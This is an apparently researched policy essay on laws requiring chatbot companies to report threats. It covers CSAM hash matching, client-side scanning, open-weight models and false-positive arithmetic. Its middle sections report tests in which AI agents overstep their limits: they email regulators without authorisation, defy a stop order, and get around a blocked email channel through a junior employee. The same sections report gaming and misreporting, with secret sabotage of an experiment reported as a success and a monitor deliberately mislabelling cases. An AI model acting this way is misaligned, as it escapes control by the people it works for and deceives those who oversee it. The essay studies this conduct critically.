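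A list of image fingerprints is harder to extend in this way. A government that wanted to find protesters would have to collect the pictures they share, hash them and add them one at a time, and it would still miss any photo taken later. On an Apple-style system, each change would also alter the published fingerprint of the list, so outsiders would know the list had changed.

Suppose a law requires chatbot companies to "report extremist planning", and a company gives that instruction to a language model. The model will apply it to new sentences in any language. An official can then widen the search without changing the law, by issuing new guidance on what "extremist" means. If the guidance includes people who intend to block a motorway, the model can start flagging climate activists the same afternoon. It can also search stored conversations for people who wrote about such plans before the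 guidance changed.

Written instructions have a big advantage over a list of abuse images because anyone may legally read them. A legislature could require companies to publish the categories they search for, log every change and wait some weeks before applying it. Auditors could keep a collection of lawful but unpopular speech, such as strike plans and angry essays about politicians, and run it through the detector after each update. This test would be roughly equivalent to Scheffler's proof that a lawful picture is not on the list.

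Publishing the details of a detector would help some people evade it, so companies will want to keep them secret. A reasonable compromise is to publish the categories and the wording that defines them, but not the technical signals that software uses to spot suspicious accounts. Companies would also need to publish the tests, since two models may apply the same wording differently.

### *Bugs in our Pockets* and the British reply

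Abelson and colleagues make the best-known case that scanning systems will expand. They are writing about scanners on people's devices, and their argument depends on five claims:

1. General scanning covers everyone, including people whom the authorities have no reason to suspect.
2. Only policy keeps the search narrow. With a software update, a scanner for shared photos could search private notes or messages.
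3. Outsiders can't fully check the targets, because abuse images are illegal to publish and a public detector is easier to evade.
4. Governments will want broader searches, and companies ultimately obey the countries where they have large sales or employ staff.
5. Determined offenders can escape, which reduces the benefit.

They conclude that scanning everyone's devices cannot reasonably count as necessary and proportionate, the European test for interfering with a fundamental right. Governments should treat scanning like wiretapping and allow it, if at all, only on specific people's devices under a court order.

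The most detailed reply from people close to government is *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms*, by Ian Levy, then technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson, technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The paper is not a statement of government policy, and it covers only child abuse.

Levy and Robinson accept that a government might try to corrupt the list. They also think it sensible to assume that someone who helps manage these lists has a sexual interest in children, since no vetting catches everyone. They propose a single list agreed by child-protection charities around the world. The charities would publish a fingerprint of the list, software would search only against the version that matches it, and independent auditors would inspect the images. Some countries would need to change their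 laws, which Levy and Robinson expect to be fairly easy.

They also rely on the people who check each match. In the US system, a company moderator looks at a suspected image, then NCMEC does, and then the police decide what to do. If NCMEC were corrupt and added political pictures to the list, the company's moderators would still notice.

They concede that offenders can generally modify an app so that it shows the scanner a harmless picture while sending an illegal one. But they divide online child abuse into seven patterns and regard this evasion as a real problem for only one of them, offenders exchanging images with each other. A child being groomed by an adult is unlikely to have disabled the detector on her phone.

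Better engineering could change some of the facts in dispute. A well-audited list would weaken the claim that outsiders can't check the targets. The grooming example is a good answer to the claim that offenders can escape detection, but it supports warning a potential victim much more than reporting the phone's owner to the police.

The dispute over government pressure is harder to resolve because it involves predicting politics. Levy and Robinson knew of no law that would let an oppressive government force NCMEC to add a picture. They also note that server scanning has carried most of these risks for years and that people have tolerated them. Abelson and colleagues could answer that governments pressure companies as well as charities, and that Apple had already removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Neither side estimates how often scanning systems have grown beyond their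 purpose in countries with independent courts. Green Dam shows that a filter can conceal political surveillance, but China's government did not face the courts or elections that might have prevented it.

One of the main arguments in the British reply doesn't apply to AI conversations. Auditors can confirm that every picture on a list shows child abuse, but they can't check in advance every sentence that a threat detector will flag. Human review would still help against secret misuse, but not against a legislature that openly widens the duty, because the company's reviewers would then have to apply the wider rule. A bill can make the duty harder to widen by listing the reportable offences in the statute and requiring a new vote to add one. Regulators should not be able to add offences by issuing guidance.

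### How far a mandate can reach

Abelson and colleagues note that if one messaging app has a built-in scanner, users can escape it by moving to another. Most people stay where their friends are, but motivated groups move together. A chatbot user can open an account elsewhere in a few minutes without persuading anyone else to move, so a mandate on a few large companies would be easier to avoid for chatbots than for messaging services.

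What a mandate could do about this depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the chat | What a duty to detect threats would require | How a user might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's ordinary servers | The provider | Monitoring software and reviewers | Use a provider that doesn't comply |
| Private computing hardware on a server | The software inside the hardware, but not the provider's staff | A detector inside the hardware that can send alerts out | Use another provider or a local model |
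| The user's device, in a company's app | Software on the device | Client-side scanning in the app or operating system | Change or modify the app |
| The user's device, from downloaded weights | The user and any software on the device | Client-side scanning in the operating system or the hardware | Use a system without the scanner |

A mandate works much as its supporters intend when the AI runs on ordinary servers, because the provider already receives the text and a government can fine the provider or block its service. Small foreign providers may ignore the law, but people confiding in a chatbot or acting on impulse may never think to look for such a provider. The users in the Florida and San Francisco cases typed their alleged threats into Claude, a well-known commercial service.

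**Private computing** is a harder case. In systems like Meta's WhatsApp mode, the phone encrypts the message for a sealed part of the server's hardware. The model processes the text there, and the provider's employees can't access it. Homomorphic encryption would avoid decrypting the text even inside the hardware, but Alsop and colleagues consider such methods to be at an early stage and often impractical.

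A government could order Meta to put a threat detector inside the sealed hardware. This would resemble client-side scanning in the way that matters most to users, because software would search conversations that the company had promised not to read. If the detector sent the text to reviewers, Meta would break that promise to everyone flagged, rightly or wrongly. If it sent only an alert, the police would have little to act on. Surveillance and arrest need strong justification, and Levy and Robinson doubt that an AI's suspicion, passed to the police without evidence, would supply it.

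**A model on the user's own device** doesn't send the conversation to a provider or any other server, and the device may even be offline. A law that requires someone to detect threats in that conversation must therefore require software on the device to do so, which is client-side scanning even if the bill uses another name. All the arguments over Apple's plan would return, except that the scanner would judge sentences instead of matching known pictures.

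If a company's app includes the model, a legislature could at least require the company to add a detector that sends alerts the next time the device connects. But the detector would be on the user's device, where he could test it for weaknesses, as researchers did with NeuralHash. He could also switch to an app without a detector.

**Downloaded weights** let people use a model without even that company. Weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training, and some developers let anyone download them. A person with a powerful enough computer can then run the model with any software he likes and delete any detector the software includes. Levy and Robinson hope that messaging services can recognise modified apps and refuse to serve them, but a model running offline doesn't need a service that could refuse it.

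Open-weight models are close behind commercial ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. He based both estimates on benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

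Most people can't run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, because the strongest open models generally need far more memory than a laptop has. To use one, they have to rent a server or go through a company that hosts the model, and a mandate could apply to that company. But the gap in capability hardly matters for violence like that at Tumbler Ridge, because a person doesn't need the best model to confide in a machine or rehearse an attack in conversation. The gap matters more for crimes that require expert help, such as making a biological weapon, where a few months' delay might give the authorities some time to prepare.

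To monitor downloaded models, a government would have to put the scanner in the operating system or the hardware. It would be hard to limit the scanner to chatbots, because an AI model is just another program and a prompt is ordinary text. The scanner would have to watch what people type into any program that might contain a model, including word processors. Abelson and colleagues compare a scanner in the operating system to the spyware that police install on a suspect's phone under a warrant. Such spyware can copy files, record passwords and switch on the microphone.

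Even this would not catch everyone, since a determined user could install a different operating system or keep an old computer. The government would then have to ban unscanned computers or accept that some people will avoid scanning. A narrower mandate, limited to conversations that a provider can already read, would leave users' devices unscanned from the start.

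## Can a model be made to report by itself?

Every law and bill discussed so far places the duty to report on a company, which can comply by running monitoring software beside the chatbot and paying people to read what the software flags. None requires model-level reporting, in which the AI that answers the user or works through the user's files decides for itself to alert somebody.

Press coverage often confuses the two arrangements. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) is about the Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend. Its headline calls him the first person locked up because an AI called the police, but the article describes OpenAI's software flagging his chats, employees reviewing them and the company informing the FBI. A model needs tools, such as an email account or a command line, to contact anyone directly. A model that can use such tools to carry out tasks on its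 own is called an agent, and the evidence on models that report comes from tests of agents.

### An email to the regulator

The best-known case is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety testing. Testers put the model to work in a simulated pharmaceutical company, where a simulated employee asked it a simple question. While answering, it found files suggesting that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Without giving the user a chance to intervene, it emailed the FDA and the health department's inspector general, and copied in the financial regulator's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica.

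The system prompt, a deployed model's standing instructions, included instructions to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. Subtler prompts produced similar but milder actions. When a post about the behaviour spread online, Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, deleted it and said the behaviour could not happen in normal use. According to BGR, he said it appeared in tests that combined "unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions".

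Anthropic also searched 414 automated test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4 and between 36 and 45 for three other Claude models. These counts include actions other than whistleblowing, and the testers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the counts don't show how often a customer would encounter whistleblowing.

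### How often models report

Other researchers have since built standard tests. SnitchBench shows an agent evidence of great harm in four scenarios and counts its emails to authorities and the press. WhistleBench, which Agrawal and colleagues released in late 2025, has five scenarios and also counts cases where an agent saves incriminating files in places nobody told it to. They found that agents reported more often when the prompt appealed to morality, and less often when they had harder tasks, more tools or a detailed workflow to follow.

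*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test, SurveilBench. It has 303 invented workplace scenarios that contain something to report and 27 that don't. In each, the agent has to summarise eleven files. It can send email, and its contacts include managers, regulators and journalists. The basic prompt tells it to act according to its values but doesn't mention reporting. Some scenarios involve public danger, such as a battery maker hiding fires. Others involve internal matters, such as an employee using the company's computers for a personal project, or private ones, such as job hunting and political activity.

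Six of the ten models reported something under the basic prompt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than 90 per cent of scenarios and the Chinese model GLM 5.1 in more than 35 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in a small share of scenarios. GPT-5.4, its smaller version, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 reported nothing.

Jeong and colleagues then ran four of the models on the older tests and on adapted emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The table shows how often each model emailed a government body about serious wrongdoing.

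| Model | SurveilBench | WhistleBench | SnitchBench | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2% | 100% | 95.6% | 100% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.0% | 83.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9% | 52.0% | 80.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5% | 20.0% | 88.8% | 14.3% |

Jeong and colleagues describe the behaviour as consistent across the tests. That is fair for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed the government almost sixty times as often on SnitchBench as on SurveilBench. This may be partly because the serious cases in SurveilBench often include records showing that people inside the organisation are already dealing with the problem. Whatever the cause, a regulator can't learn from a single test how often a model will report.

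Gemini 3.1 Pro also had poor judgement about what deserved a report. In the internal scenarios, it emailed a government body in every run. In the private scenarios, it reported the employee's behaviour to a government body in 61 per cent of runs. In 36 per cent of the private runs, it reported the employer to a government body for spying on staff, sometimes using addresses that weren't on its contact list.

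### Newer models and blocked channels

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to the middle of that year. In one scenario, an agent works for an AI company that is publishing a misleading safety result, and the company's leadership has told the agent to drop the matter. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the agent itself sent confidential information outside the company.

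Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in three runs, six models leaked in one, and six never did, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The total was nine leaks in 260 runs, far below the rates in the table. But each model had only 20 runs, and a model with no leaks in 20 could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent, by the 95 per cent confidence interval that the researchers use. They also refined the scenario against particular models, so they warn against using the results as a ranking.

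A second scenario shows how much one model's behavior can vary. A founder named Marcus is closing his start-up and has quietly paid himself $35,000. In one run, GPT-5.5, working on his laptop, sent investors a notice with a figure his lawyer hadn't approved, then removed the payment from the records at Marcus's request. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, discovered the problem, told the lawyer, and warned investors while Marcus was away, although he had ordered it to stop. *Why did my model do that* found the same variation when a model was given a funding email to investors from a company whose main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model sometimes added its concerns to the email, sometimes refused the task and sometimes just polished the text.

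Removing an agent's email access reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. In one run of the AI-company scenario, software blocked Claude Opus 4.5's message to outside auditors. The model then gave a hesitant junior employee the evidence and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which about a quarter of 100 agents turned against others that were cheating on mathematical problems. When these agents couldn't get support, they reported the cheaters through the platform's tool for software faults. They were reporting other AIs, but an agent that monitors people could misuse a tool in the same way.

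These tests mostly concern wrongdoing at organisations. None measures what an agent would do if its user threatened to shoot his colleagues, which is the situation most current demands for a mandate are about.

### Writing the duty into the prompt

Developers can make most models report with little effort. Jeong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrite the agent's system prompt to produce more correct reports and fewer false ones. This cost less than $12. They tuned the prompt only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but nine of the ten models tested with it reported between 75 and 97 per cent of the scenarios. Only GPT-5.4 mini stayed below 20 per cent.

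The new prompt specified who should be told about what, which made the models better at choosing recipients. They reported most public dangers to outside authorities and kept most other matters inside the organisation. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro became more restrained. Supporters of a built-in duty can reasonably argue that vague instructions about values and conscience caused the wild behaviour in earlier tests, and that a precise statutory rule would work better.

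The same prompt also made the agents inform on people's private lives. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.3, reported matters such as job hunting or political activity to someone in the organisation in 46 to 84 per cent of runs. Whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as reportable, and could extend reporting to other matters just by changing the prompt.

### What developers tell their models

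OpenAI and Anthropic both instruct their models not to report users on their own initiative. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behaviour, forbids models from pursuing their own goals, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)" (quoted in Lynch et al.). If a user asks for help with something illicit, the model should refuse.

Anthropic's equivalent, the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, is more ambivalent. It accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct without authorisation, once it has exhausted other options. But for now it asks Claude to rule this out almost entirely, because the model's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still raise concerns or decline to continue. Anthropic's system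 card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, still calls the whistleblowing seen in tests "unintended behavior". It advises against giving the model powerful tools where it might find evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published no comparable rules for Gemini. This gap matters because Gemini 3.1 Pro reported far more often than any other model in SurveilBench.

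A law requiring models themselves to report users would therefore order OpenAI and Anthropic to train their models to do something they now train them to avoid. The law could give Claude the authorisation it lacks by naming an official channel, but Anthropic's doubts about the model's judgement would still apply.

### What an agent can see

The best argument for model-level reporting is that an agent has access to evidence that a chat monitor would miss. A user may type only "tidy this folder" when the evidence is in the files. An agent can also act immediately, whereas Anthropic took more than three days to call the police about the threat to its chief executive. Some customers also run agents on their own servers, where the developer may have no monitoring.

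*AIs as Whistleblowers* makes this case for agents that work inside AI companies. As AI takes over research there, employees may no longer know enough about the work to notice misconduct, and those who do notice risk their careers by speaking up. In the essay's hypothetical example, an agent improving a training system discovers that its user has given an outside account access to unreleased models and switched off the alerts, so telling the user would warn the person responsible for the theft.

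The essay recommends that agents investigate before they report. If someone has removed three safety tests, for example, the agent should check who approved the change and whether better tests replaced them. The essay also concedes that agents could overwhelm reviewers with false reports, and that a malicious employee could plant evidence against a colleague.

These arguments are strongest when an employer owns the files, sets the agent's permissions and receives the report, and weaker when someone confides in an assistant at home. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) support machine whistleblowing about the companies that make the machines, but treat a disclosure about the user as an exception to confidentiality, much like a doctor's disclosure about a patient. They discuss proposals about a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot and a smart house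 that smells marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police. They themselves prefer a very high degree of privacy at home.

Slavkovik and colleagues want any machine that reports to use authorised channels, with someone to verify each claim and protection against false reports. They point out that the law has not yet settled who is liable for a wrongful report. It is also unclear whether the EU's whistleblower directive protects a person who sets up a machine to report.

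### The ledgers that looked like fraud

Suppose an accounting firm asks an agent to organise a folder of ledgers. The ledgers show repeated payments of $9,900 to an obscure supplier, just under the $10,000 at which a second signature is required. A memo in the same folder tells staff not to mention the supplier to the auditors. The agent has an email account and can easily find the regulator's address.

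The ledgers are fake. A colleague made them to train fraud-detection software and used the finance director's name to make them realistic. The note explaining this is on a drive the agent can't open.

Everything the agent can see supports the accusation. If it has been prompted to act boldly, it may send the regulator a detailed, well-written report naming the finance director within seconds. She will probably be cleared in the end, but by then investigators may have questioned her and clients may have heard about the accusation.

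A more cautious agent would first ask the finance director, who would answer that the ledgers are training data. But Marcus, the founder in the fraud scenario, gave GPT-5.5 a similar explanation. He said the line recording his $35,000 came from a scenario-planning exercise, and the model replaced it with something vaguer. If an agent rejects such explanations to avoid being fooled by Marcus, it will also accuse the finance director.

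The folder doesn't contain the facts that would settle the question. A bank statement would show whether any money moved, a company register would show whether the supplier exists, and a phone call to the colleague would probably clear things up in five minutes. An agent could make some of these checks itself if the firm gave it wider access, but it would then be searching much more of the firm's business because of a suspicion.

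Apart from the adapted Enron emails, researchers or their software invented the evidence in the experiments, so the models were accusing people of things that never happened. Anyone who wants to frame a colleague can invent evidence in the same way.

Jeong and colleagues got encouraging results on innocent files. With the tuned prompt, most models made no false reports, and the rest made them in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. But the researchers had tuned the prompt on the same 27 innocent scenarios, none of which contained an incident. Innocent files that resemble fraud would be a much harder test.

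Police and regulators would also have to decide how to treat tips from AI systems. In October 2026 AFP reported that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Investigators can't question an AI agent as they would a human witness, and it may give a different account the next time it runs.

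### Whether users could trust it

People give an agent access to their email and files because they expect it to work for them. If it might report them, some people, including many who have done nothing wrong, will withhold the files it needs. Users may also be unable to tell whether it has reported them. In the SurveilBench tests, the summaries from runs with a secret email scored only 0.2 to 1.8 points lower, out of 100, than those from runs without one.

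Jeong and colleagues questioned four models after they had made reports, and the models always admitted it. When instructed to answer evasively, the models admitted fewer than 10 per cent of their reports. A law could forbid such instructions and require agents to tell users in advance what they may report and to whom. Such notice would warn some criminals, but it would also let everyone else decide what to share.

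A more defensible design would let the model alert the provider's human reviewers, who would decide whether to contact the police. This would keep much of the advantage of having an agent that sees the files, and a reviewer could make the phone call about the ledgers. It would do little when the model runs offline on a laptop, because no reviewer is connected and the user may be able to retrain the model or remove the reporting tool.

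### Testing a built-in duty

A legislature that required model-level reporting would need a way to check compliance without relying on the model's own account of its work. In another test by Lynch and colleagues, an AI company's agent had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs while presenting it as legitimate. In one of these runs, it disabled the key step by replacing its data with zeros, reported that the run had completed successfully, and admitted the change only when the project leader questioned it closely. Ten of the other eleven models never tampered in secret, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often remarked that it might be in a test, so it might behave differently in real use. This test did not concern reporting users either, but a model with a duty to report might likewise miss cases while appearing to comply.

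Separate monitors need testing too, because many of them are also AI models. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions, in cases where it had refused on ethical grounds. When told that the correct label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When told that the wrong label would have that effect instead, it gave the wrong label 16.7 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about, and models from other companies made far fewer such errors. Still, a monitor told that its flags may lead to police action could judge cases differently as a result. A stricter definition of the labels cut the errors to 6.7 per cent, but Claude Mythos Preview then mostly failed to return a usable label, usually because it declined to choose.

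A useful test would include real threats as well as fiction, jokes and faked ledgers, and repeat each case many times with different prompts and tools. The developer would have to rerun it after every update, because models from the same company can behave very differently. On SurveilBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a small share of the scenarios, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reported nearly all of them.

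## How many reports would be wrong, and who would read them?

Even a well-tested detector could report mostly innocent people, because hardly any chatbot users are planning a violent crime.

### A worked example

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). The other inputs to this estimate are assumptions. If one user in a million is planning serious violence, that is 1,200 people. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would, in one week, correctly flag about 1,188 users and wrongly flag about 1.2 million. Only about one flagged user in a thousand would be planning serious violence.

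Employees then review the flagged users. If they keep 90 per cent of the true cases and dismiss 99 per cent of the false ones, the police receive about 1,070 correct reports and 12,000 wrong ones, so roughly one report in twelve is correct. At five minutes a case, the review takes 100,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 2,500 people.

The assumptions about the reviewers are generous, because people tend to miss things they rarely find. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching pictures for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Reading conversations is a different task, but true cases would be even rarer for these reviewers, at one in a thousand.

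A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is stricter than it looks because it applies to everything a user writes in a week. If a user sends 100 messages in that week, the system can wrongly flag only about one message in 100,000.

### Rarity and error rates

For a danger this rare, a simple approximation gives the precision:

*precision ≈ catch rate × prevalence ÷ false positive rate*

Prevalence is the share of users who are planning violence. The table varies prevalence and the false positive rate, and keeps the other assumptions the same.

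| Users planning violence | Innocent users flagged | Wrong flags a week | Hours of review a week | Correct reports to police | Wrong reports to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1.2 million | 100,000 | 107 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 million | 101,000 | 10,700 | 12,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 12 million | 1 million | 1,070 | 120,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1.2 million | 100,000 | 1,070 | 12,000 |
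| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 120,000 | 10,100 | 1,070 | 1,200 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 12,000 | 1,100 | 1,070 | 120 |

If ten times as many users were planning violence, 47 per cent of the police reports would be right instead of 8 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth has the same effect on precision, but it also spares 10,800 innocent people a week and removes 90 per cent of the reviewing. For anyone drafting a law, the false positive rate is therefore more important than the number of users planning violence, and it is the one engineers can change.

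Engineers usually lower the false-positive rate by making the detector stricter, which means missing more dangerous people. A detector that caught only half of them but flagged 0.001 per cent of innocent users would produce about 540 correct reports and 120 wrong ones after human review. Most police forces would probably prefer that to 13,000 mostly wrong reports. But the company would have failed to report 660 of the 1,200 people planning violence, and each failure could lead to a lawsuit like the one over Tumbler Ridge.

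Nobody knows the true prevalence, and outsiders can't check which row is closest to current practice. Few referrals have become public, which suggests that companies are now very selective.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025). That share is 1,500 times the prevalence assumed for violence. With the same error rates, about 60 per cent of a detector's flags for suicide risk would be right.

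Higher precision would not make police reporting practical, though. If the share has stayed the same, 1.8 million users a week now have such conversations, and many of them may only be describing how bad they feel. Almost all reports under a mandate that covered "danger to self or others" would be about suicide, and the few threats of violence would be hard to find among them.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, then about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Some of them may write alarming things without any plan to act, so the detector could disproportionately flag people who are ill by mistake.

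### Why photo matching avoids the problem

Known abuse images are about as rare as the violent plans in the worked example, but companies find them with few mistakes. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM, nearly three in a million, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). The regulation temporarily lets services scan messages voluntarily.

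The most widely used matching program, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, has an estimated false positive rate of no more than one in 50 billion. At that rate, Microsoft could expect less than one false match in the year. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would have wrongly flagged 9.6 million items.

Companies measure their errors in different ways. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024, or 0.54 per cent. Meta reported an error rate of 0.12 per cent, but it counted only decisions that it reversed, chiefly after appeals, so the rate is lower when innocent users don't appeal. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate.

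Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers, uses software to look for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child for sexual purposes. It reported that 13 per cent of the items the software flagged were false alarms. These figures are all shares of flagged items, so they describe precision (87 per cent for Yubo), not the false positive rate.

Yubo's result is useful evidence for supporters of a mandate because it suggests that a system that has to judge conversations, as grooming detectors do, can be right most of the time. But grooming is probably much more common on an app for teenagers than planned murder is on ChatGPT, and the result doesn't show how many groomers the software missed. Yubo also counted a case as correct when its own moderators took action, which is easier to establish than whether someone would have carried out a shooting.

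Legislators can misread impressive test results if they don't know what share of the test items were harmful. The Commission notes that Thorn, a US organisation that makes detection software, can set its classifier to 99 per cent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only if about a tenth of the test images showed abuse. If Microsoft ran the same classifier on everything it processes, the precision would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

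### Lawful pictures and genuine mistakes

In Germany, about half the tips turn out not to concern a crime. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 tips from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, according to a joint press release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner for child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). In 2023 there were 89,336 criminally relevant tips, according to a parliamentary question (Bundestag, 2025). In June 2026 the BKA was still receiving more than 500 tips a day, and about half were not criminally relevant (Meister, 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*).

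Meister and Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left Party member of parliament, both call this half "false reports". The term is misleading because a picture can be illegal in the United States but lawful in Germany. A company that reports such a picture has followed US law, and its detector may have worked correctly. Other tips in this half may be real detector errors, but the published figures don't separate them, so they don't show that scanning has a 50 per cent error rate.

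Vogtschmidt's underlying complaint, that the reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors, still has force, because an officer who opens a lawful picture intrudes whether or not the software made a mistake. A better detector won't help if laws differ between countries, so the company or NCMEC would have to filter reports by the law of the user's country. Chatbot companies would face the same task with threats, because a message that is a crime in Florida may not be one elsewhere.

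In a 2025 request, the BKA wrongly told Flokinet, a hosting company, that two web addresses on its servers led to child abuse material. One led to a video of the composer Hans Zimmer at work, and the other to a song by a Spanish opera singer. The BKA had automatically collected links from criminal platforms and sent them out without checking the content. It withdrew the request only after a journalist asked about it (Meister, 2026, *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*).

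Human review doesn't always catch mistakes either. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them. A Google employee reviewed them, and the company disabled his account and reported him. The police obtained his searches, location history, messages and photos under a warrant and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, the *New York Times* reported in August 2022. He had lost his email, his photos and his phone number, since Google was also his mobile provider.

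Hash matching would not have flagged these pictures, because they were new. The classifier correctly detected a naked child, but neither it nor the reviewer had any information about why the father had taken the pictures. One case can't establish how common such errors are among the more than 600,000 reports Google made that year. But it does show that a company may stand by its judgement even after the police have cleared someone. A reporting mandate could require companies to reconsider a ban in such cases.

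### Correct reports that police cannot use

Reports can also be accurate but useless. The CyberTipline received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The increase does not necessarily mean a similar rise in AI-made abuse images, because Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. Those reports contained no information that police could act on.

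Amazon had been checking data it gathered for training AI models. Riana Pfefferkorn writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that every one of Amazon's reports matched known abuse material. Amazon removed the material before training, but child-safety officials said the company had not told them where it came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports the company's reply that checks on training data can't provide the same detail as tools used on consumer services.

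The reporting form has a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies tick both for old images found in training data and for new AI-made images, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. Nearly 80 per cent of the "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material.

The remaining reports still deserve attention. In more than 182,000 of the 2025 reports, users had possessed, generated or tried to generate such material. For about 133,000 others, NCMEC could not tell how anyone had used AI.

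In 2025 more than 10 per cent of companies' reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to determine where the offence had happened, so it could not refer them to a particular police force. Twelve companies did not give adequate location information in more than half of their reports. They included Amazon's AI division, Elon Musk's xAI and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. Amazon and xAI improved significantly in early 2026.

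A chatbot mandate should therefore specify what a report must contain. A report that omits the user's location may be impossible to investigate in time, even if the company has judged the threat correctly. But requiring locations would reduce privacy, because a company would have to collect or estimate them for users who never threaten anyone.

### The people who read them

The fullest study of how police handle these tips is *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, which Shelby Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford published in April 2024. They interviewed 66 people, including police officers and staff of NCMEC and online platforms. Officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports, but their main difficulty was deciding which to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person who had uploaded a single abuse image, and officers could not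 tell from the reports that one would lead nowhere and the other to a man who was abusing a child at home.

Some platforms left out basic information from their reports or did not record whether an employee had viewed the file. Without that record, US police may have to get a warrant before opening the file. The study cites an estimate that only 5 to 8 per cent of reports lead to an arrest. Police also drop correct reports when they lack staff or cannot identify the user, so the arrest rate does not measure accuracy.

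European police show similar signs of strain. In 2023 Swedish police ran a national operation to clear a backlog of NCMEC reports, some dating back to 2018. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that the 205,000 tips from 2024 led the office to pass cases to the German states about 16,000 times, and heise online's *Sexual abuse* describes BKA staff as already overwhelmed. Part of the gap between tips and cases is harmless, because several tips can concern one person.

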